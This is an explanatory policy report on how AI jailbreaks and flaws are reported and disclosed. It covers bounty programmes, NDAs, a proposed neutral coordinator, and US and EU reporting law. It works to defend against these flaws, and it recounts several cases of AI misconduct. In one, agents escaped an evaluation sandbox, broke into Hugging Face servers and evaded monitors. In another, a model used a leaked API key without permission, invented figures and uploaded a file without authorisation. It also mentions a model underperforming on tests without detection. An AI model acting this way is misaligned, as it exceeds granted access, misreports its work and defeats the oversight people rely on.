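The terms are much looser for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which researchers can report through a HackerOne channel that Anthropic set up after the June suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use the channel without signing an NDA, can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and can send the same finding to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

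Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two subjects differently because the government pressured it over Fable 5, not because one risk is worse. The timing supports their view. But there is also a safety argument for stricter terms in biology, because defenders can patch software against an attack that a jailbreak has made easier but have no equivalent for most pathogens.

### Google, Meta and xAI

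Google's AI bug bounty pays a base reward of up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems are out of scope. That may be too broad, because Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack qualified. Presumably a prompt injection can earn a reward if it leaks a user's data, but not if it only makes the model say something offensive.

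Google wants people to report harmful answers with the feedback button in each product. Its *How we're securing the AI frontier* explains that the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. This is an advantage because models change so often. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button, they could label an answer as unsafe and had no way to describe the technique that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. These limits make the button a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, though it may work well for a single bad answer.

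Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asks people to report product bugs through HackerOne and to email its safety team about jailbreaks and prompt injections. The company promises in *Trust & Safety* to take every report seriously.

Barton-Cooper says he emailed that team in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers. One, partly redacted, showed clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience with one report, and someone at xAI may have read the email and fixed the fault without telling him. But without an answer, he couldn't know whether it was safe to discuss the jailbreak or whether he should warn anyone else.

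The terms of the main channels compare as follows:

| Channel | What it accepts | Payment | Confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Faults in products and servers | Yes | Publication possible |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and some other abuse, but not jailbreaks | Yes, but the announcement gives no amounts | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biology test | $50,000 | NDA |
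| Anthropic security bounty | Faults in code and infrastructure | Yes | Publication after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that answer set biology questions | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even for fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic biology form | Universal jailbreaks for biology, from anyone | None mentioned | No terms on the page |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | No NDA. Publication after agreeing the timing |
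| Google AI bounty | Security faults and some kinds of abuse, but not jailbreaks | Up to $30,000 | Publication possible |
| xAI safety email | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | None mentioned | No terms with the address |

Researchers can also sell a jailbreak to 0DIN, which accepts reports about several companies' models.

### Should researchers have to sign an NDA?

Developers have good reasons to require some secrecy. Participants in the biology bounties see the test questions and learn how the safeguards respond to different attacks. A working jailbreak could give dangerous information to anyone who obtains it, and even a blocked one may help an attacker find a variant that still works. A company that pays $35,000 for a finding will also want to control who else gets it. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some people might sell jailbreaks on a black market.

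Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could cause serious harm. They object that the agreements, unlike an embargo on a software bug, have no end date and don't clearly allow participants to warn other affected companies.

Suppose a researcher finds a biology jailbreak that works on GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. If she joins OpenAI's bounty to report it, she may need OpenAI's permission to tell Anthropic and xAI. She could avoid this by using Anthropic's form and xAI's email address before signing anything, but neither company guarantees a reply. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to send a separate report to every organisation that a shared vulnerability affects, but its biology NDA seems to prohibit this for biology jailbreaks.

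Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its flaws, especially when it may not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Other users complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. A few forum comments aren't enough to estimate how many capable researchers stay away, but one who does may publish the jailbreak on social media, the outcome the NDA was meant to prevent.

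I think there is a strong case for keeping the prompts, the harmful answers and the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for concealing the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak and the developer fixed it. OpenAI published about that much when AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6, so it evidently considers that safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and any other developers whose models have the weakness.

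### Legal risk and safe harbour

To test for jailbreaks, a researcher has to ask a model for harmful material, which usually breaks the developer's rules. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue. A safe harbour is the developer's promise not to do either if the researcher acts in good faith.

In its security bounty policy, dated May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it considers, "in [its] sole determination", a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities under the policy. Researchers must obey the law, avoid harming users or reading their data, and do no more than is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. They can't demand payment as a condition of reporting. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

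It is unclear whether Anthropic's safe harbour covers jailbreak research, because its policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but Anthropic invites people to report them by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same doubt about developers in general. Researchers must also be testing solely to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, which may exclude an academic comparing several companies' models for a paper. Anthropic promises not to sue, but it doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. The promise also wouldn't prevent legal action by a prosecutor or a third party, because a company can only give up its own claims.

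The policy also gives Anthropic considerable control over publication. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. The policy itself sets no deadline for this permission, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. When Anthropic reports bugs in other companies' software, it gives those companies a fixed number of days.

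Legal risk may also affect developers' behaviour. A developer that acknowledges a jailbreak report creates evidence that it knew about a danger, and anyone later harmed could use that evidence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers an incentive to leave reports unanswered. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks might "help plaintiffs establish negligence". As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony supporting a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated from this position, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

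The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. OpenAI pays for reports of biology jailbreaks despite the same legal risk. Emails could also go unanswered because a safety team is understaffed. Silence might not protect a company in court anyway, since an automated reply shows that the report arrived.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

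For their FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies, incident databases and other organisations. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe.

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. These figures may overstate the options for someone with a biology jailbreak, because the study covered Anthropic's and OpenAI's vulnerability programmes, not their private biology bounties. Practice may also fall short of policy, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

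They identified five recurring problems:

- Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways, so a researcher may have to read a lot of documentation just to find out whether a report is in scope.
- The forms ask for different information. MITRE's has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for security bugs has 7. Most ask for the model's name but not for the version, or whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product, both of which an engineer may need to reproduce the fault.
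- Organisations that receive reports rarely pass them to everyone affected, so the finder has to contact each one.
- Only one of the 12 systems gives guidance on child sexual abuse material. A researcher who saves such an image as evidence that a model can produce it may be committing a crime, and no developer's safe harbour would change that.

A directory would help with the first of these problems, and a common form with the next two. To get reports to every affected company, someone has to persuade those companies to accept them.

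### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, the website that Longpre and colleagues built, includes a directory of 15 reporting systems and a common form. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

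The site then turns the answers into a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter named. For example, a report about Claude and Gemini could go to Anthropic, Google, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and an incident database. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it privately. By default, the site doesn't store a copy.

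Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe the July release of their reporting site as a demo. Anyone can write a report, download it and get a list of suitable recipients, but so far the site delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take part. The downloaded report may still be useful, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

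FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists will review reports sent through VINCE and, where warranted, alert the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes. This should work well for a fault in code that many products share. The specialists could also alert developers to a jailbreak, but a jailbreak might not qualify for a CVE identifier.

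Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to try early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found, then corrected problems such as ambiguous terms. That is a reasonable test of the form, but not of whether developers will act on the reports. The team hasn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Proposals for a neutral coordinator

FLARE-AI can forward reports but doesn't judge their severity or negotiate deadlines, both of which a coordinator could do. Part of the idea for a coordinator goes back to a 2024 workshop, which led to a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the workshop participants called for standard reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws.

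Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a coordinator's work in more detail. The coordinator would accept reports all year round, after checking the researcher's identity. Its staff would grade each weakness using a common rubric, with help from outside specialists, so the developer would no longer be the only judge. The staff would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for developers to fix the weakness. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the participating developers. The coordinator would also publish statistics on how frequent and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

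Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement between its members, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A jailbreak reported to one member could therefore reach the others without the researcher having to contact them. But the researcher depends on the first company to pass the report on, and cannot check whether it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. A coordinator could also reach developers outside the Forum.

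The most serious objection to a coordinator is that it would hold a collection of dangerous findings. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising information about flaws creates a target for attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. A coordinator would find it harder to avoid storing them, because it has to reproduce weaknesses, discuss them with developers and check the repairs. It could delete each technique after the weakness is repaired, but it would still hold the techniques for unrepaired weaknesses, which are the most valuable to steal.

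Sending a report to more developers also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. This suggests that a coordinator should send the full technique only to developers whose models it affects and give others a general warning. The coordinator may have to test the jailbreak to find out which models it affects.

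That testing would be expensive. The coordinator would need specialists in biology and hacking, secure computers and access to many models. It would also have to repeat attacks that work only some of the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers fund the bounties, but they don't estimate the cost of running the organisation. If developers also paid its staff, people might doubt its neutrality. Small developers could struggle to take part, since they would have to do some work to connect even FLARE-AI's standard reports to their own systems.

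Participation would also be voluntary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that legal and regulatory pressure will persuade developers to cooperate, although they also argue that fear of liability makes developers ignore reports. The two claims can be consistent, because a developer may prefer to have no record of a jailbreak but has more reason to show that it responded once a coordinator has a dated report.

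A developer that doesn't answer its safety inbox could also ignore the coordinator. Coordinators sometimes publish software bugs that a vendor has ignored, but publishing a jailbreak would mostly help attackers. The statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would put some pressure on slow developers without revealing how any jailbreak works.

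## Which weaknesses does the law require anyone to report?

American and European rules mostly require reports of events, such as deaths, break-ins and attacks in progress. A few provisions also apply to weaknesses that nobody has exploited, but several of them take effect only in 2027 or later. If a developer learns in December 2026 of a universal jailbreak for its newest model, and nobody has used it to cause harm, in most cases no law requires the developer to report it promptly.

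| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does the public learn of it? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Only through an anonymised yearly summary | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Only through an anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
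| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code of practice) | Not as a rule | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Not as a rule | Not in practice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | The maker must tell affected users | Yes |

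### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
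- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

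These thresholds are high. If thieves copied the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was physically harmed. If someone used a jailbreak to make a poison that killed ten people, the developer could argue that this was not a catastrophic risk, because the definition starts at more than 50 casualties.

Deception by a model is the only weakness the law requires anyone to report before someone has been harmed, and the law exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, but this probably would not have to be reported, because the testers had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring.

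SB 53 also excludes risks from information that anyone can get in much the same form elsewhere, which resembles a score of zero for capability gain. But the other source can't be another foundation model (a category that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), so a developer can't excuse a jailbreak by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

New York copied these definitions almost word for word, but its deadline is shorter (72 hours instead of 15 days) and harder to postpone. In California the period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until its investigation ended. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the period begins as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a formal conclusion.

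In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

In New York, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty for failing to report of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For these developers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller developer that trains a big enough model must also report incidents but doesn't face this penalty. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect.

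The public won't see individual reports, because both states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. California's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027. So few developers are large enough to qualify that the state may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved.

Members of the public can submit reports too. New York opened a portal on 10 November, and large developers must register there by the new year (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). But the states ask the public to report critical safety incidents, and a researcher's unused jailbreak would not meet that definition. New York's office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

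### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In both cases the trigger is a serious incident, which the Act defines as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
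- serious harm to property or the environment

One death meets the threshold, which is much lower than California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The requirement also includes harms that the American laws do not cover, such as illegal discrimination by a hiring model.

For general-purpose models, the duty applies to providers whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Since August 2025 these providers have had to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

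The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds deadlines for developers that sign it. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is harmed, so Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office about the imagined theft of Mythos 5 within 5 days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to companies that don't sign.

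For high-risk systems, the Act sets its own reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. This duty has no practical effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers are already using

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the only law in the table that can require someone to report a vulnerability. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. These duties cover products already on the market, wherever the manufacturer is based, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

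The duty to report begins when the manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers submit one report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it goes to both ENISA and a national response team (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). That team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but can delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons.

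For example, criminals might discover a prompt injection that makes an AI assistant installed on people's phones forward their email. If the manufacturer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must also tell the affected users. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Including mitigating measures is useful because a developer may be able to make a prompt injection much less likely to work without ever removing the fault.

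If a researcher discovers the same attack first and tries it only on her own account, the manufacturer doesn't have to tell the authorities. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes a similar recent case, in which researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to look for faults under OpenAI's bug bounty. Through a vulnerability in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, they got into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. They didn't explore sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed the faults they reported. Because the researchers weren't malicious, their break-in wouldn't count as active exploitation, even though a criminal could have done great damage the same way.

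The CRA covers jailbreaks less clearly than prompt injection. A chatbot that exists only as a website generally falls outside the Act, though an installed app can bring the online service behind it into scope. Even then, the person using the jailbreak is usually a customer with permission to use the service, so a developer could argue that they broke its rules of use but did not attack its system.

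ENISA's platform for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities will accept voluntary reports of other vulnerabilities and near misses in a later phase, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act also covers "stewards", organisations that support open-source projects, but their reporting duty does not begin until 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

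### Exceptions for weaknesses nobody has exploited

So the law does mostly require reports of events. There are several exceptions:

- Developers that sign the EU code of practice give the AI Office a report on each model, including the limitations of its safeguards. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that their case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily do that.
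- In California now, and in New York from January, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.
- From December 2027, under the CRA, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component made by someone else must report it to whoever maintains the component. Manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed.
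- Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the national authorities immediately, without waiting for an incident.

The code of practice is the most useful of these for jailbreaks, but it leaves much of the judgement to the developer, who can consider a jailbreak minor and conclude that its case still holds. The American summaries are less useful because they come at fixed times. A developer could learn of a jailbreak the day after a release and publish nothing about it until the next release. The quarterly reports concern internal use, so they needn't mention a weakness that only customers could exploit.

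American developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company has publicly claimed that its safeguards resist universal jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons, and then learns of one that works, repeating the claim could break the law, but the company could still say nothing about the jailbreak.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring reports of events rather than weaknesses. Some jailbreak probably exists for every model, so a duty to report them all would produce a constant stream of mostly unimportant reports. The office receiving them would also hold a collection of working attacks, as a coordinator would. But a law that requires reports only after a catastrophe gives the government no chance to prevent the first one. A duty limited to severe weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks for weapons, would avoid most of the volume,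 but it would need an agreed severity scale, which doesn't exist yet for biology and is still in draft for hacking.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents used an internal package repository to exchange messages and got onto the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. One found exposed Hugging Face credentials, which the agents combined with several vulnerabilities to run code on Hugging Face's servers, as Rai recounts. Nobody was physically hurt, so California's law would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the code covers the models involved. New York's law and the CRA's reporting duty weren't yet in force. None of the incident duties would have required OpenAI to report the earlier weaknesses that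 let its repository carry messages and its agents reach the internet.

### What audit laws add

An outside audit can find weaknesses before they cause an incident, but neither California nor New York requires one. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

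Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and combines reporting requirements like California's with independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. Suppose an Illinois auditor learns of a working jailbreak. If the developer had promised to retest its safeguards after every change and hadn't, the auditor would presumably report the missed tests and cite the jailbreak as evidence of why they mattered. If the developer had kept all its promises, the jailbreak might not belong in the report. Financial auditors have a similar problem when they find a weakness that doesn't affect any claim they are checking.

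An auditor normally reports to its client, here the developer. The incident reporting duties in California and New York fall on developers, so they don't require an auditor to tell the state what it finds. An auditor could report a critical safety incident through the public channel, though a confidentiality clause might discourage it. The Paypers mentions no separate duty for Illinois auditors to warn the state about a vulnerability, but a short news summary could easily omit one.

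California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. This could help a developer or customer avoid a careless auditor, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to report vulnerabilities to the state. Its requirements for auditors would begin in 2027 at the earliest.

A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would add annual outside safety audits and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also charge fines by the day, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million instead of $3 million.

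The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University. According to Infobae, the centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the regulator review developers' safety frameworks. It could find weaknesses that a compliance audit would miss if developers give it enough access.

The White House Accord of September 2026 also includes an outside auditor or evaluator, so on paper its signatories have accepted more outside checking than California requires of them. But none of the accord's four layers commits them to reporting vulnerabilities or incidents to the government or the public. An auditor's findings would presumably go to the company and a committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face criticism but no fine.

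### A European standard for disclosure policies

No law in force requires AI developers to explain how outsiders can report a jailbreak. SB 53 requires some means of contacting the developer, but an ordinary email address would do. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 is stricter. According to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026), organisations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy to comply with it. The policy must explain how to report a vulnerability and what will happen to the report.

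Under the standard, developers should also supply security updates where possible and notify the organisations that operate their systems. They need contingency plans for models that are hard to update, and they must treat a major update as a new release for security testing. A hospital that runs an AI system could therefore expect a warning from the developer. None of the incident laws guarantees one before an attack.

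ETSI, a European standards body, published the standard in late 2025. Woolslayer expected EU member states to adopt it as a national standard by late 2026, but adoption wouldn't make it law. It will probably influence companies mainly through buyers and auditors who ask for it. For example, a public hospital could make compliance a condition of its contract. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and so gains if companies take the standard seriously.

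The standard would be a major change for the many AI vendors that have no reporting channel. It would do less for researchers dealing with the leading developers, which already publish policies. A company could meet the requirement and still exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty, as Google does, or impose a confidentiality agreement with no end date.

### OpenAI's own reporting scheme

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a scheme to investigate and publish cases in which its models misbehave. Rai explains that any employee can flag a possible incident, which goes through one of several review tracks depending on its complexity. The reports will cover unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight and failures of existing safeguards.

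OpenAI also disclosed six examples from the previous six months of training and evaluation. In one, a model found an exposed API key (a kind of password for an online service) in a public repository and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures it needed, it invented them. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet without the user's authorisation so that it could cite the file.

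Neither example seems to qualify as a critical safety incident under California law, so OpenAI's scheme is much broader in this respect. It can also be faster, because OpenAI plans to publish some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them, if that would help others understand a new risk. Other developers could then check their own models for the same behaviour.

But this reporting is voluntary. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and no regulator can fine it for leaving one out. OpenAI stresses that the six examples don't show how often such behaviour occurs. When a serious incident affects another company, legal and security requirements and responsible disclosure take priority over prompt publication. That is sensible if the other company still has a vulnerability to fix, but it could also delay reports of the worst incidents. OpenAI says it wants serious incidents to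 eventually reach the US government through a suitable mechanism.

### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

A model can also be dangerous without having any flaw, because it is very good at something like hacking. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for telling the US government about such abilities early, based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A developer or outside researcher who finds a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular risk, before the ability became public.

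In one worked example, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems. The developer tells the coordinator, and the government and developers then use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. The government can't stop people from using the tool, but it can follow progress in the field and start developing countermeasures.

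The proposal depends on companies knowing which abilities to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, some companies would report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. Others would report too little, fearing that the law wouldn't protect reports outside the definition. A duty to report severe jailbreaks would create much the same incentives.

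O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to create the coordinator and strengthen the reporting rules under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. California's quarterly summaries are a partial substitute, but they go to a state emergency office and cover only the risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

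Other parts of the idea now exist in voluntary form, though it isn't clear that the proposal led to any of them. They include CAISI's testing agreements, the government clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and Anthropic's promise of early access to its most capable models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing closely resembles the first worked example, but a company runs it instead of the government.

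## How much should be published about a weakness, and when?

California and New York keep individual incident reports confidential, and the law rarely makes a developer publish anything about a jailbreak that nobody has used. The finder and the developer therefore mostly decide what the public learns about a weakness. Publishing can help people protect themselves, but attackers also read what is published.

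### What defenders and attackers learn

Users can act on a warning before a fix exists. If a hospital learns that hidden text in an email can hijack its AI assistant, it can temporarily disconnect the assistant from the inbox. The hospital stays exposed if only the developer and a few partners know about the weakness.

Anthropic faced this complaint in 2026. It had required the roughly 50 organisations testing Mythos to keep the software vulnerabilities they found confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports criticism that this could leave smaller organisations open to attack. In May Anthropic changed the rules to let partners share findings and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

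Publicity also puts pressure on developers. Research on software from the early 2000s suggests that vendors patch a bug faster once it is public, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It is less clear that publicity leads them to write safer software in the first place. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment has this effect, and he found some anecdotes of vendors who didn't respond to it.

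Published results also let outsiders check a developer's claims. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. A buyer who has only each company's own description can't tell which model is harder to misuse.

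Researchers learn from published attacks too. For its tests in July 2026, FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from papers, public code and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). An attacker could build a similar collection from the same sources.

### When does publication favour defence?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. One factor is "counterfactual possession", or whether someone would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If attackers already know a technique and defenders don't, publishing it mainly helps defenders. Another factor is whether an adequate defence exists. Without one, attackers can use the published knowledge and defenders can do little to stop them.

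Software bugs often meet both conditions, because other people may well find them and the vendor can usually write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from software security, and couldn't assume that publication would also help defenders more than attackers in AI. They argued that this balance differs between scientific fields, and that AI needs disclosure policies suited to its own problems.

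They were writing about AI research in general, before chatbots had today's safeguards. Experience with jailbreaks somewhat supports their caution. Timm and colleagues say developers block the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the idea behind a prompt often still works after someone adapts it. That is why FAR.AI rewrote most of the techniques it collected instead of copying them. A published method can therefore help attackers long after the developer has blocked the original prompt.

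Defences have improved a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered safeguards in May and July 2025 and described them publicly. About a year later, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI tried. The two companies had developed their own defences, so publication didn't cause that success. The value of publication depends on whether other companies adopt what they read. In July 2026 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still cheap to jailbreak, although their developers, xAI and Google, had access to the same descriptions.

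Shevlane and Dafoe's concern applies most clearly to attack methods. It applies much less to defences and test results because they give an attacker little to copy, although knowing how a classifier works may make it easier to look for gaps.

### Will someone else find it first?

The argument for keeping a weakness secret is weaker if attackers are about to find it themselves. In a simple model, other people find it at a constant rate *r* per day. The chance that at least one of them has found it within *t* days is

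1 − e^(−rt)

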